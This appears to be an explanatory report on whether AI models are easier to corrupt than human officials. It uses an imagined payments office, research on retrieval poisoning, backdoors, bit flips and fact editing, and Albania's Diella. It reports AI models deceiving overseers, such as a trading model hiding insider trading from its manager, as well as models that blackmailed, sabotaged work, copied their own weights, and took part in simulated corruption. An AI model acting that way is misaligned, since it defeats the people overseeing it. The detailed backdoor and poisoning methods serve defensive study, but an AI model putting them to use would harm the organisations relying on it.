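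Models with retrieval are hard to protect against false updates because operators want them to accept new facts. A model that rejected every document that contradicted what it learned in training would be safe from this kind of forgery, but it would also ignore real changes to the register.

Zhurekbay and colleagues also had models compare the retrieved passages with their own knowledge before answering. With GPT-5.2, this cut the success rate of all five kinds of planted document they tested to between 4 and 12 per cent. With Mistral-7B, some kinds still succeeded up to 86 per cent of the time. So a strong model can use what it already knows to resist planted documents, at least when the operator sets it up to do so.

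This result may not apply to the payments office. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, such as the number of episodes in a television series, and a large model may well have learned the answers in training. It cannot have learned private records, such as whether an office approved a particular supplier last Tuesday, so it has no knowledge of its own to check the database against, and greater capability may help less.

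A model can also refuse to answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer when it received planted text, while small open models often repeated the false claim. Yet in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave the planted answer between 37 and 90 per cent of the time. Different instructions may explain the gap, since a model is more likely to decline if its operator has told it that it can.

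Forgers can deceive a model more often by repeatedly revising their evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 correctly judged 95 per cent of the hardest false claims to be false when it was given no planted evidence. That figure fell to 39 per cent when it was given fabricated evidence, and to 25 per cent after five rounds of revision to that evidence. The test measured only whether the model adopted the false claims, because it received the evidence directly and not through a retrieval system.

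True documents sometimes protect a model better than its own knowledge does. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) studies AI agents that share a store of notes and have no other source of information. When the store held one false entry and no true one, the models repeated the false value in 97 to 99 per cent of tests. When it also held a true entry, 15 per cent of 160 answers gave only the false value and another 29 per cent gave both values. The choice of model mattered much more here: the false value appeared in 60 per cent of answers from Qwen, an open model, and 16 per cent of those from a proprietary one. When the store held three or more false entries and a true one, the share of answers that gave only the false value rose to 42 per cent.

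*MIRAGE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ordinary documents. A single planted document became steadily less effective as the number of correct documents in the database rose from one to five. Correct evidence was not always enough, however. In one example, GPT-5-thinking described a genuine Reuters report as "evolving, conflicting early accounts", which made the planted story look like the settled version.

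This protection depends on the truth being recorded more than once. An encyclopaedia may state the same fact in several articles, but a supplier register normally has one entry per supplier. In the experiments by Lu, He, Solanki and their colleagues, the attacker could add documents but not change or delete existing ones. But someone who edits the sham company's only entry replaces the true evidence with false evidence. For a register, the 97 to 99 per cent found with an uncontested false entry may be a better guide than He's 11 to 16 per cent.

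### Who can write to the database

All of these success rates apply only after the attacker has got something into the database. To estimate the risk to an office, it is necessary to include the chance $P(W)$ that the attacker manages to write to it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(W)\, P(R \mid W)\, P(A \mid R)$$

If one attempt in 50 to plant a document in the register gets past the controls, and a planted document succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the attacker succeeds in 0.8 per cent of attempts. The experiments set $P(W)$, the probability of getting past the controls, to 1 by design.

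Outsiders can realistically add text to the data some systems use. Anyone can send an email to a public address or put up a web page, and many wikis accept edits from strangers. Chang and colleagues found that a single malicious email could make a system built on GPT-4o send out secret keys in more than 80 per cent of trials, when the user had only asked for a summary of messages on a common topic. To alter a locked payments register, however, an outsider would need a stolen password, a flaw in the software or the help of a clerk, and each of those may be harder to obtain than the experiments imply.

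A database can also mislead a model when nobody has written anything false. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed, and gave models the old version. Given one outdated document, a small Llama model abandoned 30 per cent of its correct answers and a small Qwen model 37 per cent. When the instructions told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, so the problem was not a general difficulty with using documents.

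In 50 further tests, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was to answer, so that the guidance was in force in one version and out of date in the other. This changed the models' answers only modestly. When the researchers also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, two large models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of the 50 cases.

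In the payments office, a firm that lost its approval in March could still get paid in June if its old approval letter were in the database and nothing recorded the withdrawal. Adding an end date to the letter would help a capable model reject it, provided the date was correct and nobody could change it unnoticed.

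## The view that machines are easier to alter: changing the training data or the weights

Locking the register protects the payments office only if the model that reads it is sound. Someone who can change the model's training data or weights can get the sham company paid without altering any document. The altered model keeps the same name and interface, and it may handle ordinary invoices just as well. A bribed officer also looks unchanged, but has to keep lying to colleagues and may lose their nerve or spend the money too visibly.

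### How a model learns a backdoor

Data poisoning means putting harmful examples in a model's training data. Training corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, and a forged example changes the weights in the same way as a genuine one.

Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred forged invoices into the office's training data. They come from firms that never passed any checks, but each is labeled as correctly paid and has the same odd string of letters in its payment reference. No genuine invoice contains the string. Training therefore adjusts the weights to link the string to payment, because that link reduces the model's errors on the forged invoices without adding errors on the genuine ones.

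The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model pays any invoice with the string in its reference and handles all others normally. The office could test it on thousands of ordinary invoices without finding anything wrong, because none of them would contain the string.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models hard to corrupt. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. To supply 0.1 per cent of those tokens, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

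The number of poisoned documents matters much more to the success of an attack than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

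The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, whatever the size of the model. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest models' training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest models'. One possible reason the same number was enough is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

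Gibberish is easy to measure, but producing it would not help the owner of the sham company. Souly and colleagues also tried a more useful backdoor at a later stage of training, when developers refine a model with chosen examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Again, the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

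The 250-document result is too limited to show that a small number of documents can poison language models of any size, which is what Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the leading models are far bigger. The experiment also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complex behaviour, such as approving one firm's invoices and writing a plausible justification each time, may need more examples.

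The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to publish them and hope that the developer collected them and that they got through its filters. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray", but they describe a case where it worked. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories, and the text became part of the training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then exploit it to get around the model's safety limits.

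### When clean data makes the poison work

Diluting bad training data with good data made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and adding good data can even make an attack succeed. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that consisted entirely of numbers, so the resulting data contained no German.

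A fresh copy of the model, trained on those 5,000 lists, never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the training with 100,000 extra lists, which the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The copy now answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the longer training was not the cause.

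One model can pass on a language to another through lists of numbers only if both start from the same weights, as earlier research had found. But adding clean data also made poisoned data more effective in a simple image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained the classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". When they put the patch on other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

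The likely explanation is contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list, so the data do not show which of the two goes with German. A trainee in the payments office who has seen only blue invoices, all of them paid, has no reason to think the colour matters. Once the trainee has seen hundreds of white invoices refused, blue paper starts to look like the reason for payment.

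Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share $L$ of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 per cent is not a confirmation.

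This attack needs more access than one that uses 250 web pages. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The language experiments covered only two small models at the refining stage. The attacker may not have to create the contrast, though, because the genuine invoices in the payments office would supply it. Anyone who checked the forged batch by training a model on it alone might find it harmless.

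### Changing a single stored digit

An attacker can also change the weights directly after training. A computer stores each weight as a row of binary digits, or bits. One common format uses 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for the fraction, which holds its significant digits. A bit flip changes one bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit is flipped. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, give the example of a weight of 0.5 in a layer where all the weights lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight to 0.500488, which would make almost no difference. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to 32,768, which can outweigh the contributions of all the other weights in the layer.

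A number that large may also crash the program or show up in a check of the weights. Guo and colleagues therefore searched for bit flips that did great damage while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. They tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, stored in a 16-bit format. The models scored between 53 and 77 per cent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge before the attack, and all of them scored zero after one flip. Guessing would have given about 25 per cent, so the models had presumably stopped producing usable answers.

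An office would soon notice a model in that condition. Some single flips do more specific harm. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identified bits that, when flipped, made a model state falsehoods or give harmful replies. But the flips chosen to elicit harmful replies also reduced average accuracy to about 5 per cent, compared with 57 per cent after random flips. A model that inaccurate would be nearly useless for its normal work.

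A fraudster needs a model that works normally except in one case. The attack in *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) came closer to this than earlier ones. It flipped fewer than 50 bits to make models give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first US president, and it did much less damage to unrelated answers.

Bit flips can also make a model more expensive to run while leaving its answers mostly sensible. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied models that send each token to a few of many specialised components. A small number of these components largely control when the model stops writing. Disrupting them made the models write for longer, which would be expensive for customers who pay by the token.

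All of these attacks require a lot of access. The attacker has to know the exact weights to work out which bits to flip, and three of the four studies also assume that the attacker can run a program on the machine that holds the model. Someone who rents space on a shared server might meet both conditions for an open model, whose weights are public, but attacking a proprietary model with secret weights would be much harder. Success also depends on the hardware. Guo and colleagues (2026) note that the first successful attack on DDR5, a recent type of computer memory, worked on only one of ten modules, although later work produced flips more reliably.

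### Rewriting one fact

Researchers have developed methods that edit individual facts in a model's weights, leaving most of the model unchanged and avoiding the expense of retraining. One of the best known, ROME, finds a layer that seems to store the fact and alters a single block of weights there. Such an edit might change a model's output from "Marie Curie discovered radium" to "Marie Curie discovered krypton."

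Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these editing methods could also serve an attacker, because they need little computing power, are precise and are free to download. One of them changed ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights in less than seven seconds, once the preparation was complete. Editing can also plant a backdoor. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues imagine a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans, where an attacker edits the model to approve any application containing certain words. Earlier researchers they cite planted backdoors in about two minutes with as few as 15 examples.

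Inserting a false fact into a model can leave its general abilities nearly intact. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the editing method ROME to insert false facts into three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models then gave the false answer 87 to 99 per cent of the time, up from 21 to 24 per cent before the edits. In a separate check on Llama3-8B, five false edits lowered the model's score on a test of yes-or-no questions from 62.2 to 61.1 per cent and left its score on a mathematics test at 99.6 per cent.

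A more detailed test would have raised suspicion. Mao and colleagues also asked questions unrelated to the edited facts, and models edited with ROME kept their original answers only 41 to 50 per cent of the time. General test scores can evidently hold steady while many individual answers change.

The false facts also carried over poorly into reasoning. On questions that required several steps, Llama3-8B recalled the edited facts every time but reached the answer that followed from them only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent before the edit. An edited model in the payments office might answer that the sham company is approved, but omit it when an officer asks which approved firms can supply printer paper.

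One reason may be that the edit hides the old fact without erasing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that many edits had in common. Switching off a fixed set of these weights, 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the edited layer, made the model prefer the original fact again in 68 to 82 per cent of edits that had not been used to choose the set. The old fact must therefore still have been in the model. Their analysis suggests that an edit produces an exaggerated signal that overrides the original fact in later layers.

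In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that editing was much less reliable than earlier studies had reported. They let each model write out its answer and had another model judge the meaning. With a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, a single ROME edit produced the new answer only 36 per cent of the time. Even when an edit had changed the model's immediate answer, the model's step-by-step reasoning often returned to the old fact. After a long series of edits, the success rate fell to 1 per cent. Mao and colleagues used different models and scoring, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

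A method that supplied the new fact as text, without changing the weights, succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the same reasoning model. Ren and colleagues were studying how best to update a model for honest purposes, but the comparison applies equally to an attacker. If the payments model looks up suppliers in a register, altering the register is likely to work better than altering the weights. Editing the weights makes more sense when the model has no database or the attacker cannot write to it.

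The attacker may not have to break into the office's computers, because the office could install the altered weights itself. Anyone can download an open model, change it and publish the result on a public website under a similar name, perhaps with a claim that it performs better. Youssef and colleagues point out that these websites do not verify how a modified model was made.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

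Attacks on a model's training data or weights can aim at sabotage or at subversion, in which the model serves the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three kinds of subversion: systematic bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. The table applies their scheme to the payments office.

| Aim | What the payments model might do | How easily the office might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Make more mistakes, or take longer and cost more | Ordinary performance tests usually show it |
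| Systematic bias | Favour suppliers from one country in close cases | Repeated tests on similar cases can show it |
| Basic backdoor | Pay any invoice with a secret string in its reference | Tests miss it unless they include the string |
| Secret loyalty | Look for ways to benefit one firm, and change tactics to avoid detection | No single trigger or pattern gives it away |

Bias is the easiest kind of subversion to find because it affects so many answers. An evaluator can ask a model hundreds of politically sensitive questions and see which way its answers lean. People may still disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and removing a bias is harder than finding it.

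A secret loyalty is a disposition, planted in a model, to covertly advance one party's interests. To act on it, the model would have to recognise opportunities, plan and adapt, as a corrupt officer can. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the attacker might plant it with the same kind of poisoned data as a simple backdoor, and that the main difference is how capable the model is. In their 2026 report they judged that models could not yet scheme for an attacker but might soon be able to. Models have become considerably more capable since, so that judgement may be out of date.

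One argument for seeing people as the weaker point is that a person can help to hide their own corruption, as Williams did. A capable model with a secret loyalty might do the same, and that possibility weakens the argument.

The harm such a model could do depends on what its operator lets it control. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a hidden disposition may have no effect in a system without the authority to act on it. A payments model needs an officer to accept its recommendations unless it can release money itself.

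Matsuoka also warns against blaming the weights for every hidden behaviour. A rule planted in an agent's stored memory or configuration can lie dormant until triggered, just as a backdoor in the weights can, but replacing the model would not remove it because it is stored outside the weights. Matsuoka analysed a scenario in which a later message activates such a rule in many agents and they all start destroying data. Researchers had demonstrated the parts separately, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026.

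### Which route an attacker would choose

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data a greater threat to leading AI developers than direct tampering with the weights. Outsiders can attempt it through public web pages, and the poisoned examples leave no obvious mark on the finished model. They think tampering with the weights is easier to notice because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and record how well each one performs. Setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise sharply increases the model's errors compared with the last saved copy.

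These are crude forms of tampering, however. Changing one fact or flipping one bit within the normal range leaves no block of zeros, and an edit may barely affect general test scores. Some attacks also happen after the developer finishes training, on somebody else's machine. The ranking is therefore more convincing for a company that keeps careful records of its own training than for an office that runs a downloaded model.

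Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for what they call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the genuine weights with its weights. The replacement would not show the sudden decline that reveals random tampering, but checking it against a digital fingerprint of the genuine weights would expose it.

Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about insiders in the later stages of training. Most of the data for these stages is private, so an attacker usually needs access from inside the company. That access is hard to get, but someone who has it can study the company's filters and write examples that will pass them. They also think developers probably check this data less strictly than text from the public internet, because developers expect strangers to be hostile and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

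Filtering the training data may not help much, even when developers do it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a study called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told an AI model exactly how a poisoning attack worked and what the resulting backdoor looked like, but the model still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Developers also often buy examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate those firms, though they note that researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of web pages.

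Someone who wanted to alter a model could try to bribe either an executive or a junior engineer. Executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have less power, but they work directly with the training data and the weights, and their actions attract less attention.

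## The view that a corrupted machine leads back to people

When a bribed engineer alters a model, the corruption is human even though the crooked decisions come from a machine. Critics of automation expect this to be the usual pattern. They argue that replacing officials with a machine only moves the opportunity for corruption to the people who build it, supply its data and run it.

If a model replaces the officers in the payments office, the owner of the sham company no longer has an officer to bribe, but can still offer money to the contractor who prepares the training data, the clerk who maintains the register or the administrator who can change the model's instructions. Any of them could now influence which invoices get paid, but checks designed for officers may leave them out because they don't approve invoices.

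The view is trivial if it means only that some person is behind every deliberate attack. It helps an organisation decide whom to watch only if somebody with trusted access took part or was careless. Some attacks don't fit that description, such as Pliny the Liberator's, in which planted text got into DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek's developers may have screened the data badly, but vetting them for debts or grudges would not have kept the text out.

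### Albania's AI minister

The best-known attempt to take people out of corruptible decisions comes from Albania. Its National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI to build Diella, a chatbot that helps citizens with online government services. It launched in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister and gave it a role in public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports on its first speech to lawmakers, given by video.

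Rama argued that Diella lacks the ties that make officials corruptible. He said it needs no pay and has "no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania", according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025). He also said that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear retaliation, according to Briefly's *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption*.

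All of this is true of a chatbot, but it leaves out the owner. Anliker reported in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that Rama also called Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father". He may have been joking, but the remark would not reassure a firm bidding against a friend of the prime minister.

Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people in December 2025, including AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. Both were placed under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for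 kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two company owners, but had not indicted anyone.

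No evidence has emerged that anyone used Diella itself for fraud, according to *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*, a September 2026 report by the news agency EFE published by Vanguardia. The project to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders either. Diella had barely started the job, though. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear almost a year after the appointment. The head of Albania's procurement agency told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

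Diella is therefore not an example of a corrupted machine, but the accused officials ran the agency that would have controlled it. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) reports that Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, raised a question with The New York Times about whether Diella's makers could have set it from the start to pass doubtful contracts or give the government false data. Outsiders could not answer this because, according to DW, the government had published no details of the training data, the code or the human supervision.

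Prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring companies through unlawful tender criteria, and two other defendants of frightening competitors into dropping their appeals, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Neither method requires anyone to tamper with the machine that compares the bids. If an official writes a requirement that only one firm can meet, a model that works correctly will still choose that firm.

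In November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. He also plans for Diella to manage a virtual file on each business so that firms won't have to gather documents for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. These files would work much like the register in the payments office, and someone who could edit them might decide which firms qualify. Manual checks would help if the people doing them could see who had changed a file and who had written the criteria.

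Rama has a better case for simpler services. Albanians used to queue and pay bribes for a birth certificate that they now get free with one click, he said in remarks published in 24 Orë's *Rama*. He is not a neutral witness, but his account is plausible. A birth certificate has one correct version, the applicant notices if it doesn't arrive, and an official who no longer handles the request can't demand a bribe for it. Choosing between bids, by contrast, takes judgement, which leaves room for favouritism. Rama called fully automated procurement complicated and said work on it was continuing.

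### Bribing the person who writes the rules

Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* defines "corrupt AI" as the abuse of AI systems by people with public power for private gain. The definition covers both systems built for a corrupt purpose and legitimate systems that people exploit. For example, a doctor could change a few pixels in a photograph of a harmless mole so that an image-recognition system, though working as designed, classifies the mole as cancer. The doctor could then prescribe expensive treatment.

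Bribing a developer can achieve more than bribing an official, because a bribed official breaks the rules for one bidder, as Transparency International points out, while a developer can change them for everyone. If a developer alters a procurement program to favour certain firms, every later decision will follow the program correctly, so an auditor who checks only whether officials obeyed it will find nothing wrong. The culprit also has an excuse, since in a complex system a biased result may look like an accident of training.

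Automation also removes people who might have reported the fraud. Suppose that rigging a tender takes three officials, each with a one-in-ten chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is one in a thousand. If one equally corruptible engineer can rig the tender by changing the code, the chance is one in ten. This calculation overstates how hard the officials are to corrupt, because colleagues seldom decide independently. A junior official who sees the director taking part has less reason to refuse and fewer people to tell, and the alleged group in Albania included an agency's director, her deputy and a former deputy director of the Tirana police.

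Having fewer people to corrupt also means having fewer people to watch. An office with 200 officers has to worry about the debts and grievances of all 200. After automating, it might allow only five people to change the system and record everything they do. The office would then be safer than before if it watched those five, but more exposed if it assumed that automation had removed the risk.

Transparency International accepts that digital services have limited officials' discretion and therefore their opportunities for corruption. Its main remedy is to let outsiders, as well as state authorities, inspect the code and the data. It wrote shortly after ChatGPT's release, when most of the documented harm from AI was accidental, so it warns that developers could be bribed rather than documenting cases of it.

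Code and training data are harder to inspect when an organisation buys its model. Private companies develop most AI tools, and Transparency International notes that reluctance to disclose this material is widespread. The buyer then has to trust a supplier that can change the model's behaviour with every update.

### Harm that nobody arranged

A corrupted machine can be traced to a corrupt person only if such a person exists. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model acting as a trader received an inside tip about a share. Its instructions indicated that management disapproved of insider trading, and nobody had bribed a developer or poisoned the data, but the model traded on the tip and consistently hid the real reason from its manager.

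Martin and Mercer doubt that the model meant to deceive in the way a person would. Its goal was to make money. Most employees would find it obviously implied that it is best to do what the management says, but that implication had no effect on how the model pursued its goal. Similarly, if a manager told a model in the payments office to clear every invoice by Friday, it could mark unchecked invoices as checked.

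Martin and Mercer compare such systems with human insiders on five characteristics that vary across known human cases: intent, outside influence, covertness, timing and access. Intent and outside influence vary separately. A spy may act deliberately under a foreign state's direction, while a careless clerk acts for nobody. A model with a secret loyalty would be close to the spy. The trading model had no handler and, on Martin and Mercer's reading, no human kind of intent.

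They suggest that an AI insider might be harder to detect than a human one, because it works faster and its training data may include every known insider case. Their shorter RUSI article, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, states more definitely that AI insiders will be harder to find. The cautious version is easier to defend, because no count of undetected AI insiders exists and an employer can search a model for bad behaviour in ways that no employee would tolerate.

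Most human insiders turn against their organisation after they join it. A model may already be harmful when an organisation installs it, or it may change later because of new data, an attacker's instructions or what Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep adjusting a system's instructions until its behaviour goes wrong. The organisation can at least record each update and test the model again afterwards, but it has no such record of an officer's new grudge.

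Both employees and AI systems tend to gain access over time. Employees often keep their old permissions when they change jobs. AI systems usually start with more access because organisations install them to handle large volumes of information. A system might then gain further access by convincing a manager that it can't do its work otherwise. An office can limit this by letting a payments model recommend payments but not edit the register.

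Martin and Mercer also compare accountability, where the difference between people and machines is much larger. A court can punish an officer, but nobody has settled whether a machine can be held accountable in any meaningful sense, or who should be held accountable in its place. Albania never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court, as Vanguardia reports. If a system causes harm that nobody intended, an investigation may find that several people contributed and each acted reasonably.

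### How alike human and AI insiders are

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues make a stronger comparison in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from June 2026. They call the potential insider risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. Most of the writers work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

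The memorandum takes two conditions for being an insider from US government definitions. An insider has authorised access and does something that can damage national security, whether deliberately or not. Models increasingly meet the first condition. The US military runs them on classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used its AI platform, GenAI.mil. For the second, the memorandum cites research in which models leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere or lied to their overseers.

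The conclusion follows from these conditions, but they are very broad. A badly configured backup program that copies secret files to a public server also meets them, and few people would call it indistinguishable from a spy. The comparison holds best for damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whether an analyst or a model sent it. It holds much less well for causes and remedies, as the memorandum's own proposals show. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in conditions that resemble its job and deliberately try to provoke misconduct. An agency can start each test with a model that remembers nothing of the last one, whereas an analyst would soon realize they were being tested.

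The memorandum also argues that models may pose a higher risk than people, because most existing insider programmes cover only "a person". An agency could remove this practical difference by rewriting its rules. By the end, the memorandum makes a wider claim that nothing in the evidence supports, which is that the models themselves, not just the risk, are functionally indistinguishable from human personnel.

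Pistillo and colleagues cite real betrayals by people, including Hanssen and Montes, but their evidence about models comes mainly from experiments. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in controlled, adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to ordinary use, although they also cite a few anomalies outside the laboratory.

### How much depends on the model and how much on the rules

People may still be responsible when a model misbehaves without anyone having corrupted it, because they chose the model and wrote the rules it works under. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) put language models in charge of simulated government institutions, such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. Each model had a role, powers and limits, and a separate program passed messages between the models and worked out the consequences of their actions. The researchers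 compared three sets of rules labelled communist, socialist and US federal, which stand for simplified arrangements of power and oversight, not real countries. The socialist rules spread out authority and made oversight collective.

The researchers then used another AI model to look for corruption in all 28,112 segments of the transcripts. They compared its verdicts with human judgements on 200 segments and found substantial agreement. The table shows the share of runs with at least one clear case of what they call core corruption, meaning direct abuse of authority or an exchange of favours or money.

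| Model | Communist rules | Socialist rules | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the rules affected corruption more than the model did, except where a model was corrupt in nearly every run. The first two rows mostly support this. Changing the rules moved GPT-5-mini's rate by up to 45 percentage points and Claude's by up to 60, while swapping one model for the other under the same rules moved it by 18 to 65 points. The largest change of all, 65 points, came from swapping models under the communist rules, so the choice of model sometimes mattered more.

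The samples are small, probably about 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and rules, judging by the percentages. If Claude had ten runs under each set of rules, then at the 95 per cent confidence level, zero corrupt runs would be compatible with a true rate as high as 31 per cent, and six with a rate as low as 26 per cent. A single flagged segment was also enough to count a whole run as corrupt, so longer runs were more likely to be counted as corrupt.

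Their explanation for the exception, that sufficiently capable models under weak constraints overwhelm the effect of the rules, is less convincing. Qwen3.5-4B, which was corrupt in every run, is a small open model, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B did somewhat better under the socialist rules. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more capable than either and were corrupt far less often. Differences in training seem a more likely cause than capability, though they did not test this.

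When the researchers removed the political labels and reran GPT-5-mini, they saw the same broad pattern of failures, so the words "communist" and "socialist" were probably not responsible. They did not repeat this check with the other models. All the main results also come from one simulation program, and its way of settling disputes between the models may have influenced the outcome.

The most useful result for an organisation may be that the ranking of the two better models depended on the rules they worked under. Claude was the less corrupt of the two under the communist and socialist rules but the more corrupt under the federal ones. A payments office that chose a model because it had behaved well elsewhere could choose wrongly. It would need to test the model under the office's own rules, with the same powers to approve payments as it would have in use and the same people checking them.

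## How firmly people hold their conclusions

An office that has people check a model's payments relies on them to reach a sound conclusion and stick to it. But an officer might judge the same invoice differently in June than in January, or give up a correct answer because everyone else in the room disagrees or because of a false record. Psychologists have mostly tested these weaknesses separately, and people are much less prone to some than to others.

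### Giving the same answer twice

Fingerprint examiners are a good group to test because they are trained and make the same kind of judgement every day, and researchers can know the right answer. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them so. For each pair, examiners could decide that the prints came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that there was too little detail to tell.

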